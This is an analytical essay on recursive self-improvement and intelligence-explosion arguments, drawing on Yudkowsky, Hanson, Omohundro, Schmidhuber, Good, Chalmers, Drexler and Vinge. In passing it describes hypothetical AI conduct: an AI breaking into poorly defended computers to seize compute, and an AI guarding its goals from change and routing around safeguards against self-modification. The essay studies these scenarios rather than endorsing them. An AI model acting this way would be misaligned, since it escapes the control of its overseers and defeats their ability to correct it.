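The bonds are equally good in both cases, and the only difference is where the interest goes. Yudkowsky warned that no such equation would describe a real AI. He used it to explain why he did not expect old trends to continue once AI began to redesign itself.

### Why most loops fizzle out

A program can close this loop and still get almost nothing from it. Run an optimising compiler on its own source code, and the result is a faster compiler that produces the same output as before. Running it again adds nothing. Yudkowsky then imagined a compiler that never has time to finish looking for improvements, so that a faster version finds more of them. If the first round makes it 20% faster, and the extra speed brings in new improvements in proportion, the second round takes the gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%.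 Each gain is a fifth of the one before. If *k* is the further improvement that each unit of improvement brings about, the total follows from a standard sum:

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k} \qquad (k < 1).$$

If *k* is 0.2, the compiler ends up 1.25 times as fast as it started, no matter how many rounds it runs. EURISKO, a 1980s program that could rewrite the rules it used to rewrite rules, also stopped finding improvements.

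When *k* is above 1, the sum has no limit. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with the 57th layer in place and the last control rod pulled far enough out, *k* reached 1.0006. The reaction doubled about every two minutes, or 1,155 rounds of fission, and Fermi let it run for 28 minutes. At 0.9994 it would have died away, so a single layer could determine whether the reaction grew or shrank.

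Yudkowsky himself said that the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction is loose. All fissions are alike, but an AI can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so it has to keep inventing new ones. He thought EURISKO lacked the insight that people have, where an insight is a piece of abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easy to solve, as calculus did. An AI that could do AI theory would have insights about its own design.

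Yudkowsky concluded that a mind rewriting itself would probably either stall or improve explosively. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he thought that unlikely. His 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* made returns on reinvested intelligence the central question.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson thought people had been improving their means of improvement all along. He argued that many important innovations let people deliberately change something they couldn't before, which opens up more ways for everything else to grow. Writing preserved what earlier generations had worked out, science organised the search for more, and engineers now use computers to design computers. He asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as recursive. If the older changes count too, history has plenty of precedents,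 and in the recent ones no small group suddenly overtook the world by using better tools to build still better tools.

Robin Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that does nothing except improve a set of tools, use them to improve one another and keep the results to itself, until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand computer professionals. Few people have been so right so early about a technology so well suited to improving itself. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools never seem to have made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson's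 explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights before it works well, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that a computer mouse doesn't design better mice. Engelbart could make typing and editing easier, but the hard part of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and he had no way to improve the parts of the brain that do that. If editing is a tenth as important as Engelbart supposed, the 20% improvement he hoped for becomes 2%. And if a single company produces only 1% of the progress it relies on and buys the rest, making its staff 50% more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5%. But Yudkowsky wrote that the outcome might have been very different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

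Hanson also tried to test the theory against history. If changes to the improving process matter most, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than anything since, with writing and science next. But he argued that humans, farming and industry each seem to have raised growth rates by similar amounts. He found it implausible that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much. For industry, he gave more credit to networks of specialists than to the scientific way of thinking, which had appeared in many times and places without much effect. Yudkowsky protested that Hanson was reading too much into the theory and admitted that he had not thought of farming at all. In his account, farming mattered because it led to surpluses, then to cities and specialised work, and so to writing.

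This part of the exchange leaves the main question open. Yudkowsky is right that nobody in these examples redesigned a brain, so they can't show what would happen if somebody did. For the same reason, he has no example in which rewriting a mind led to a runaway. He was extrapolating from an argument about feedback. Hanson complained that people who make such arguments usually pick two things that speed each other up and leave out everything that slows them down.

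Hanson's better objection is that being free to change your own design doesn't mean you know how to change it well. In 2010 he compared minds to cities. New York is enormously valuable, but nobody deeply understands why it works, and nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and use it to build a city that makes all the others obsolete. A city works because people got many details right. If minds are similar, an AI with full access to its own code would improve by many small steps, and it would have little advantage over everyone else taking similar steps. Yudkowsky thought that the architecture of a mind depends mostly on deep insights, in which case one project could get far ahead.

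### Whether the argument makes self-rewriting necessary

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued mainly about whether one AI could outpace the rest of the world, while Vinge's definition of the Singularity allows the whole world to speed up together. So even if Yudkowsky was entirely right in that debate, it would not follow that the Singularity needs a mind that rewrites itself. If Hanson was right that ordinary tools and institutions are already recursive, that is a reason to think a runaway could happen without any mind altering its own design.

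Yudkowsky also saw routes to a sudden rise other than self-rewriting, which he called the largest factor but "nowhere near being the only such factor". The difference between chimpanzees and people came about without it. He imagined an AI improving itself so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. It breaks into poorly defended computers on the internet, and the extra computing power speeds up its progress before it has rewritten anything important. He also remarked that humanity is already in a foom relative to the rest of the biosphere, which by his own account people achieved with brains whose design stayed fixed.

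LessWrong's entry on recursive self-improvement does offer an argument that self-modification is necessary. It claims that if people never learn to modify their brains, each new discovery will eventually take more knowledge than anyone can acquire in a lifetime, and progress will stop. This is close to Vinge's worry that people are the bottleneck. But a limit set by the length of human lives does not apply to every mind with a fixed design. A program that never changes its code can still run for centuries or hand all its knowledge to a copy. It would eventually hit some limit, since a fixed method of thinking presumably can't solve every problem, but that limit might be far beyond human ability. And if people or machines replace it with a better program, progress can continue without any program changing itself.

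The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has broadened. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the term for an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms, and complained about people who extended it to farming. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for cases ranging from an AI doing most of the research to people still doing almost all of it. A forecast of recursive self-improvement in this broad sense is therefore not evidence that anyone expects a machine to rewrite itself.

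The same LessWrong entry suggests that self-improvement would be harder for systems not designed for it, such as neural networks, than for a seed AI. That seems right, since nobody writes a network's weights and they come with no explanation of what they do. But the most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and they became so capable without the readable source code that the AI in Yudkowsky's argument works on.

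### Why an AI might want to improve itself

A seed AI improves itself because its programmers built it to. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal would try to improve itself, even if nobody had asked it to.

If a system chooses actions by working out which will best serve its goal, and it can change itself, it has a strong reason to improve its own reasoning. Most actions help only once, whereas better reasoning helps with everything the system does afterwards. This is true whether its goal is to win at chess, cure a disease or make money. Self-improvement is therefore an instrumental goal, meaning one worth pursuing because it serves other goals.

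The argument holds only if the system cares about results far enough into the future for the improvement to be worthwhile. Suppose a program plans delivery routes, takes six minutes over each, and could halve that time by taking five hours to rewrite its search method. The rewrite saves three minutes a route, so it is worthwhile only if more than a hundred routes remain. A program that has ten routes left and cares about nothing beyond them should plan them with its existing method.

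The system must also choose actions by their consequences, because a program that just maps inputs to outputs may never consider changing its own design. It has to expect that a better design exists and that it can find one with reasonable effort. It also has to be fairly sure that the changed system will still pursue the same goal. If a chess program became much more intelligent but stopped trying to win at chess, the change would not serve its original goal. Omohundro accepted this last condition and concluded that such systems would try to protect their goals from change.

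A capable agent with a long-term goal could plausibly meet these conditions, and it would then have a reason to improve itself. But it might not be able to, just as many people would like a better memory and don't know how to give themselves one. A runaway also doesn't require machines that want to improve themselves if people keep wanting to improve them, and Vinge expected competition to keep people doing so.

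Omohundro's own discussion of safeguards also counts against a strict need for self-modification. He considered a system built with a revulsion against changing its own machine code. The system would still benefit from the improvements, so it would look for another way to get them. It might build improved versions of itself as separate machines, put the new algorithms into outside assistants, or hire somebody else to do the work. If he is right, an AI can get most of the benefit of rewriting itself without changing its own code.

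### The Gödel machine

The most precise design for a self-rewriting system is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. It changes itself only after proving that the change is worth making.

The machine starts with a program in two parts that share the computer's time. One part interacts with the world and collects rewards that measure how well the machine is doing. It can use any existing method for choosing actions, good or bad. The other part searches for proofs.

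The proof searcher works from axioms, written by the designers, that describe the machine's hardware, its starting state and its whole initial program, including the proof searcher. They also describe how rewards arise and what the designers know about the environment, which may be only a set of probabilities. The axioms give the machine a very detailed model of itself and, together with the usual rules of logic and arithmetic, let it prove theorems about its own future behaviour.

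The searcher then generates possible proofs systematically. Along the way it proposes rewrites, each of which is a program that would change some or all of the machine's code. For each rewrite it looks for a proof of one particular theorem. Write *u* for the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life, given its state and its environment. The target theorem is that, at a stated time *t*,

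$$u(\text{make this rewrite at } t) > u(\text{do not make it at } t \text{ and keep searching}).$$

If the searcher finds a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the method for choosing actions, the proof searcher and even the rule about waiting for a proof, as long as the theorem covers the change.

Schmidhuber showed that any rewrite made in this way is globally optimal, in a particular sense that follows from the right-hand side of the inequality. The value of waiting includes the chance that further search will find a much better rewrite. So when the machine switches, it has proved that switching now is better than waiting. If its axioms are true, it can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a large one.

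This result is weaker than the word "optimal" suggests, because the theorem covers only the rewrites the machine makes and does not guarantee that it will make any. If the searcher never finds a suitable proof, the machine runs its initial program forever and wastes part of its time on the search. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some good rewrites may be impossible to prove good from the axioms.

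In practice, the target theorem is very hard to prove because it compares two entire futures, each containing a complicated program, an uncertain world and all the rewrites that might follow. Experts can take years to prove that a small piece of ordinary software meets a fixed specification. AI systems that write machine-checked proofs of famous conjectures have made the search for a proof look less hopeless than it did in 2003, but they don't supply the axioms. Nobody knows how to write a true and useful mathematical description of a hospital or a stock market, and a proof from false axioms doesn't guarantee that its conclusion is true. Later self-rewriting agents have mostly tested their changes instead of proving that they help.

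The Gödel machine shows that a program can describe all of itself, reason about that description and replace any part of itself without contradiction. It is much weaker as an account of how a runaway would start, because it includes no estimate of how often the program would find a useful proof.

### The Löbian obstacle

When asked about the Gödel machine in 2008, Yudkowsky agreed that it was the kind of self-improving loop he had in mind, but he thought the problem was harder than Schmidhuber seemed to believe. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), which he wrote with Marcello Herreshoff, explains one difficulty that arises when an agent that acts only on proof wants to hand control to a new version that follows the same rule.

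Suppose the agent reasons in a formal system *T* and takes an action only if *T* proves that the action will achieve its goal *G*. It has designed a faster, smarter successor that also reasons in *T* and follows the same rule. Before switching the successor on, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will achieve *G*. It can't check the successor's actions one at a time because it doesn't know what they will be, and it would have little need for the successor if it could work them all out in advance.

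It does know that the successor will take an action *b* only after finding a proof in *T* that *b* leads to *G*. So it would like to reason that there will be a proof, and therefore that *b* really will lead to *G*. That requires *T* to establish

$$\mathrm{Prov}_T(b \to G) \rightarrow (b \to G),$$

which amounts to *T* vouching for its own proofs. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 when a system of this kind can do that. For any statement *φ*,

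$$\text{if } T \vdash \mathrm{Prov}_T(\varphi) \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

In other words, *T* can prove "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true" only when it can already prove *φ*. If *φ* is a contradiction, this gives Gödel's result that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. The agent can therefore approve a successor's action if it has itself proved that the action will work, but it can't give general approval to actions it has not foreseen. It has excellent reasons to trust its own methods, which its successor shares, but its rule prevents it from acting on that trust.

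The agent could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the successor has the same problem, so it must choose a still weaker successor. An agent that starts with a hundred such levels can approve a chain of only a hundred successors, each able to prove less than the one before, whereas self-improvement is supposed to make each successor more capable.

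In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, called the wider problem Vingean reflection, after Vinge's point that people cannot predict in detail what a greater intelligence will do. A chess player facing a much stronger program, for example, can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the program, but can still be confident of losing. A self-improving agent needs well-founded confidence of this kind about its successor. Work on the problem has turned to agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements instead of requiring proof. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that comes to trust its own future judgements in this way and avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, although it is far too slow to use.

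The obstacle is the same whether an agent rewrites itself or builds a separate successor, because either way the agent has to approve decisions it can't foresee. The obstacle therefore gives no reason to think a runaway must take one form or the other. It doesn't rule out a runaway either, since it affects only agents that require proof, and engineers routinely switch on machines after careful testing alone.

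Yudkowsky wanted proof for the sake of safety. He hoped for an AI that could modify itself a billion times in a row and keep its original values. If each change had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting those values, they would survive all billion changes only about 37% of the time, and no amount of testing could establish even that level of reliability. But he did not expect such a proof to come before a runaway. In what he considered the default case, researchers with shallow insights build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its values may drift, and it learns to make changes that are guaranteed to preserve them only after it has become much more capable. By then, the values it protects may no longer be the ones its makers intended.

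## The view that building better successors is enough

The machines that Schmidhuber and Yudkowsky described improve by changing themselves. Decades earlier, I. J. Good had proposed a simpler arrangement in which each machine designs a better one and none has to alter itself.

### Good's argument

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once somebody has designed a good enough machine, people can put it to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. The version that everyone quotes came later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He compressed the rest into a couple of sentences, which Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, unpacks. In full, the reasoning goes like this:

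1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than any human can.
4. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the new machine and to each one after it, so machine intelligence will leave human intelligence far behind.

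In Good's argument, the machine that does the designing is always separate from the machine it designs. Good doesn't rule out the designer using what it has learned to improve itself, but the argument works just as well if it never does. The designer doesn't have to want a better machine either, since in the 1959 version people put it to work.

Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. If those principles turned out to be very different, it would be more natural to call the later machines new than to call them repeatedly repaired versions of the first.

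Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, but nobody designs a modern computer alone. A machine that outperformed every individual engineer might still do worse than a company of ten thousand, though its owners could presumably close the gap by running many copies. The last step has a more serious weakness, because the definition makes the first machine a better designer than any human but doesn't guarantee that the second is a better designer than the first. If the second is more intelligent in other ways but no better at design, the explosion ends after one round.

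Vinge quoted Good's paragraph in 1993 and wrote that it had "captured the essence of the runaway", although he thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge was therefore endorsing a mechanism in which machines design other machines. Later writers often described it differently. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make "themselves smarter". That is accurate if it refers to machines as a class, but most readers will picture a single machine working on its own mind. That picture has largely prevailed. *Against the singularity hypothesis* describes growth through the recursive self-improvement of artificial agents as perhaps the best-known form of the idea.

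### Chalmers's version

Chalmers restructured the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a specific premise. He defines AI as at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as being as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that people will create AI within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+.

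Getting from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. The usual way to make a human-level intelligence is to have a baby, and there is no obvious way to improve this method so that it produces more intelligent babies. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar drawback, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks much more promising. If a month of training produces a human-level system, a better learning algorithm or a longer run will probably produce a better one. The first AI need not contribute to this step and could be switched off while its makers improve the method.

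The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method extends without limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that his argument only needs a method to extend slightly past the human level. He expects the more intelligent systems to come up with new methods from then on.

For the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers adds the premise that Good's argument lacked. Write *A*₁ for the first AI+, *A*₀ for whoever created it, and *A*ₙ₊₁ for a system that *A*ₙ creates. Let *I*(*A*) be the intelligence of a system *A*, let *B*(*A*) be the intelligence of the best system that *A* is able to create, and let *δ* be the difference in intelligence between *A*₁ and *A*₀. The proportionality thesis holds that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In the form that the argument uses,

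$$I(A_n) - I(A_{n-1}) \ge \delta \;\Rightarrow\; B(A_n) - B(A_{n-1}) \ge \delta.$$

Since *A*ₙ₋₁ created *A*ₙ, the best system that *A*ₙ₋₁ is able to create must be at least as intelligent as *A*ₙ. Combining the two facts gives

$$B(A_n) \ge B(A_{n-1}) + \delta \ge I(A_n) + \delta.$$

So each system can create one that is more intelligent than itself by at least *δ*. If every system does what it can, then

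$$I(A_n) \ge I(A_0) + n\delta,$$

and enough generations will reach AI++, provided that the scale of intelligence is a sensible one. (On a badly chosen scale, a great many steps of *δ* might add up to very little.)

This derivation concerns only what each system can create, so it works whether *A*ₙ₊₁ is a separate machine or an extensively altered *A*ₙ. Chalmers treats the two as interchangeable when he considers a system able to improve itself "or to design further systems".

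The proportionality thesis is the part most likely to be false. Intelligence may have a ceiling, or returns may diminish from one generation to the next, as they did for Yudkowsky's imaginary compiler. Greater intelligence may also fail to bring a proportional gain in design ability. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley illustrated this last possibility with a parody. If we trained a superteacher who surpassed every existing teacher, it could train even better teachers, since training teachers is part of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers points out that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. A designer of AI has an advantage over the superteacher because it can design the pupil's brain as well as the lessons.

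Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't require general intelligence, only an ability that grows together with the ability to create systems that have it. Programming is a plausible example, since a better programmer may be able to write a program that programs better still. If scientific reasoning improves along with programming, it will also grow rapidly. Good's machine had to surpass people at everything, but in this version a machine that wrote bad poetry could still start the process.

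In each premise, Chalmers claims that the step will happen unless a "defeater" prevents it. A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, an effective ban, and a decision by people or machines not to create successors. Chalmers doesn't count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion trivial. If the proportionality thesis is false, for example, his argument fails.

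### Drexler's research without a researcher

Good and Chalmers both describe one system designing the next. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks that even this is more than a runaway requires. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from the way people already develop AI, which is to divide the work into many tasks and use software for more of them each year. His central argument has three steps:

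1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The tasks in AI research and development that nobody has yet automated are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all of AI research and development, a little at a time.

Drexler assumes the first step because he thinks anyone who takes advanced AI seriously should accept it. The second step is hard to deny. The conclusion describes a technology that increasingly improves itself without any particular machine improving itself.

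Drexler could already point to examples from 2017, in which researchers used programs to search for better training settings, better rules for adjusting a network's weights, and better network architectures. People still had to choose the range of possibilities each program would search. Drexler expected that work, like fundamental innovation, to depend on human insight for some time. But even narrow automation lets researchers test their ideas faster, including ideas for automating more of the research.

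The tasks are also loosely connected. Developing a training algorithm, writing a benchmark and designing a chip take different skills, and no system has to be good at all of them. Drexler concludes that general-purpose agents that transform themselves have "no natural role" in the process, although it could eventually produce them.

Drexler thinks a self-improving agent would be no simpler than a whole research organisation, even though it may seem simpler. To go on improving itself indefinitely, the agent would have to do everything the organisation does, from inventing methods to testing the results. Combining all those functions in one agent removes none of the work and adds the problem of making them fit together.

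Drexler's alternative is that "stable systems build stable systems". An online translation service, for example, doesn't need to be able to develop translation software. Its developers can use far more computing power to produce the next version than the service uses to translate any page, and they can test that version thoroughly because it won't change after release. Developers can also pool experience. A self-driving car that learned only from its own trips would improve slowly, whereas a central developer can train new software on millions of miles of driving a day and send it to every car. Drexler accepts that when new code automatically replaces old code inside a system, people may reasonably call this self-modification, but he doesn't think it should be the default model of how systems improve.

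Drexler suspects people expect otherwise because they are thinking of animals. An animal must change itself to learn, exist continuously, and pursue goals in the world. He lists all of these as optional for an AI system. People also tend to treat learning and competence as one thing, since humans have both. But an expert who lost the ability to form new memories might still solve a difficult problem brilliantly, and a released AI model can do expert work without learning anything from it.

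Part of this view is a prediction about incentives. Drexler thinks that if AI services could do everything people wanted, including developing new services, nobody would have a compelling practical reason to build a self-transforming agent. He may be wrong about what people will want, but that wouldn't affect the three-step argument. A better objection targets the word "all" in that argument. Choosing which proposed experiments get to use the laboratory's computers is also a human task, and it may be among the last to be automated. Until then, the whole process might have to wait for people to make that choice.

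Drexler returned to these claims after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. He had expected many specialised systems, but one kind of model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers adapted it to particular jobs with prompts and further training. He conceded that language models had brought general agents closer than he had expected. They had also weakened his argument about complexity, because a single network had so many different abilities. He now thought people would probably build general agents, even though AI services had made them less valuable, but he still held that self-transforming agents have no natural role in recursive improvement. The most striking use of AI in AI development at the time fitted that claim, since developers were using language models to generate training data for other language models.

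### Three generations without self-modification

Suppose a company has a language model, *A*, whose weights have not changed since its training ended. *A* solves a certain kind of hard programming problem about once in a hundred attempts. The company has it write a large number of these problems, each with a test that any correct solution must pass, and then attempt each one 200 times. A separate program runs the tests and keeps the solutions that pass. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success on a given problem is

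$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87,$$

so the company gets correct solutions to about 87% of the problems from a model that nearly always fails. *A* also suggests changes to the company's training code. Engineers try them on small networks and keep the few that help.

A data centre then uses the improved code to train a new network, *B*, from random starting weights. The training data includes *A*'s rare correct solutions but not its failures, so *B* might solve a fifth of such problems at the first attempt. The company moves its customers to *B* and retires *A*, whose weights have not changed since its training ended.

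*B* does the same work, but it writes problems that *A* could never have solved and finds that some of *A*'s tests accept wrong answers. It also rewrites the slowest part of the training code. This time a program that *B* wrote decides which changes to try, and the engineers only approve the final list. The data centre trains *C* from scratch on the results, and *B* goes into the archive with *A*.

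*B* is better than *A* partly because of *A*'s work, and *C* is better than *B* partly because of *B*'s. This is recursive improvement, but no model has changed itself. One could argue that the company has changed itself, which raises the question of where one system ends and another begins. *A* also doesn't have to know that its work will lead to its replacement. It could edit the training code as an ordinary programming job.

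The example relies on problems whose solutions can be reliably tested. If the task were to suggest promising research ideas, *A* might still succeed once in a hundred attempts, but nobody could quickly pick out the successes, and *B* would learn from the bad ideas along with the good ones. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider inadequate evaluation one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive improvement.

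### What the term covers in 2026

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI helps with AI research and the resulting systems help even more. They explain in a footnote that they mean "self" in a "purely structural" way, in that the process feeds back into itself, and that "recursive auto-improvement" would suit them equally well.

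Genewein and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms by analogy with how humans became more capable. In the first, which they compare to genetic evolution, AI systems produce better architectures, training algorithms or chips for the next generation. These determine how capable a system could become with ideal data and enough computing power, and how efficiently it uses the data and computing power it gets. Human genes change slowly, but AI systems can edit code quickly and precisely, so Genewein and colleagues think this mechanism could matter far more for AI than genetic change has for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

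Data can drive improvement, as culture does among people. A proof, a software tool or a worked solution saves effort for whoever uses it next. Later models can train on such material or look it up while they work. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go in roughly this way. It learned from games it played against itself, while its underlying design stayed the same.

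The remaining mechanism is cooperation. Agents that specialise use fewer resources for the same work and can put the savings into more agents and further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food, even with every earlier physics book available. They are unsure how much specialisation will matter for AI. Today's agents are often copies of one general model with different prompts, and groups of them tend to gain more from working in parallel than from real specialisation.

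In the example, *A* contributed through code and data. This classification sorts improvements by what gets better, so an agent that rewrites its own code and one that writes its successor's code both belong under code and designs. Self-modification is one way to use these mechanisms, but none of them requires it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of the ways in which AI might lead to catastrophe, put the point as a formula:

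$$\text{recursive improvement} \not\Rightarrow \text{one AI rewriting itself}.$$

They read Good as describing feedback in technological development, which can run through a mixture of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers. They also separate three easily confused claims: that AI can help with research, that improvements in AI make it more helpful, and that the process could sustain itself with little human direction. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two.

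Only the last claim is about what Sienicki and Sienicki call autonomous recursive self-improvement, and even this doesn't require self-modification. In a data centre with no people in it, each fixed model could train the next indefinitely. Self-modification can also happen without much autonomy, since an assistant could rewrite its own code while a programmer checked and approved every line.

Defining a term broadly does not show that the processes it covers are powerful. Genewein and colleagues think weak forms of recursive improvement already occur, for instance when AI helps design chips, but they say the process might fizzle out fairly quickly.

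### Whether the successors would rewrite themselves anyway

One objection is that this route only postpones self-modification. If AI systems can design any kind of AI, they can design a self-modifying agent, and sooner or later somebody will ask for one. Drexler agrees, and expects advanced AI services to make such agents easier to build. Since many people want them, he thinks somebody will succeed unless others prevent it. In his view, however, the main line of AI development leads to superhuman abilities without these agents.

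If self-modifying agents appear only after fixed systems have designed superhuman systems, they can't have been needed to start the Singularity. Even if they appeared earlier and took over the research because they were faster, that wouldn't show that fixed systems would have stalled without them.

Showing that self-modification is necessary requires identifying a point past which fixed systems cannot design anything better but self-modifying ones can. A ceiling on intelligence or diminishing returns would not show this, because either would stop both kinds of system. Motivation might make a difference, since a machine that cares about its own survival could be willing to improve itself but refuse to build its replacement. That would prevent better successors from being built only if the decision were up to the machine, and in the example the company decides.

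A better candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep gaining skills from experience without losing old ones. Genewein and colleagues report broad agreement among researchers that the current approach of training a model and then freezing its weights won't be enough to reach human-level general intelligence, and they list continual learning among the missing ingredients. If they are right, the systems that lead to the Singularity will probably have to change themselves in some sense. But they also note that some people use "continual learning" for any reuse of what a system has produced, which need not involve constant changes to its weights. An agent that saves what it has learned and looks it up later would count, but it would be self-modifying only in the weak sense that any assistant with a memory file is.

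Frozen models have also achieved a lot without the missing ingredients. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and another run that translated a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks. It would be rash to name a level of research ability that such models can't reach.

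Competition might still favour self-modification, because an agent that updates itself every night doesn't have to wait months for a new model. But Drexler's point about pooled experience applies to research agents as much as to cars. If a laboratory runs a million copies of an agent and each retrains itself only on its own work, each learns from a millionth of their combined experience. The laboratory could pool that experience and send the result back to every copy, but it would then be doing the job of Drexler's central developer.

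## The view that groups, networks and copied brains could suffice

Some writers expect superhuman intelligence to come from a combination of people and computers, of networked devices, or of human brains copied into software. No single part would have to be superhuman or rewrite itself. For example, a laboratory that pools the work of a million copies of one agent depends more on how it combines them than on any single agent.

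### Building on people

In 1993 Vinge observed that people who talk about creating superhuman intelligence usually have an AI project in mind. He described an alternative, intelligence amplification, which uses tools, interfaces and networks to increase what people can do. He thought this was very likely a much easier route, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Someone improving a search tool doesn't have to work out what a mind is and build a complete one, as an AI researcher does, because the person using the tool supplies the understanding.

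Vinge thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. To take this further, he proposed combining human intuition with computer power on hill-climbing problems, in which a program looks for the best solution by repeatedly taking whatever small step improves the result. He also wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a program, and office networks that would make a group of people more effective than its members. He compared designing such networks to inventing rules of order for a "combination organism".

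The largest of these projects was the Internet, which Vinge described as a combined human and machine tool. He suspected that the computer systems of the day would have collapsed under their own complexity if the people running them could not have asked for help on Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion groups. Progress was fastest here, and he thought it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

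Chess has since tested part of this idea. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer, and for some years such teams could beat programs playing alone. Chess programs then became so strong that a human partner can rarely improve their moves. Vinge (2010) wrote more generally in *The Technological Singularity* that, however good the networks become, the human side is "limited to a few billion people", while the machine side has much more room to grow. If the machines supply most of the later gains, amplification gradually becomes AI to which people contribute little. Vinge paraphrased the writer David Brin's suggestion that the computers would then act as an extra layer of brain, while the human part would supply desires and goals.

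Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer than AI, but he concluded only that it might give people more options. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". People have also evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, and a machine built from scratch might be more benign. Vinge (2005) credited a version of this worry to his friend Mike Gannis, who said the only person he would trust to become a god first was himself. Vinge proposed encouraging public research and spreading the benefits widely. He also hoped that amplified researchers could keep up with events as the runaway approached, at least if they were amplified gradually.

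### Networks that might count as a mind

By 2008, when Vinge wrote *Signs of the Singularity* for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he had two network scenarios. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes his definitions. In the Internet Scenario, humanity and its networks, computers and databases become effective enough "to be considered a superhuman being". In the Digital Gaia Scenario, the network of microprocessors embedded in everyday objects reaches that level, and people need not be part of it.

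The phrase "to be considered" leaves a lot to the observer's judgment. Vinge accepted this and thought the Internet Scenario was the most likely to leave room for argument about whether the Singularity had happened, since there might be no explicit sign of a superhuman player. At a conference in 2007, Rodney Brooks asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network, and Norvig said it had not. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny because the everyday world would become so strange. Vinge wrote that "reality itself would wake up". He pointed to Karl Schroeder's novel *The Sunless Countries*, in which people ask dust motes for an aircraft and the motes evolve one on the spot.

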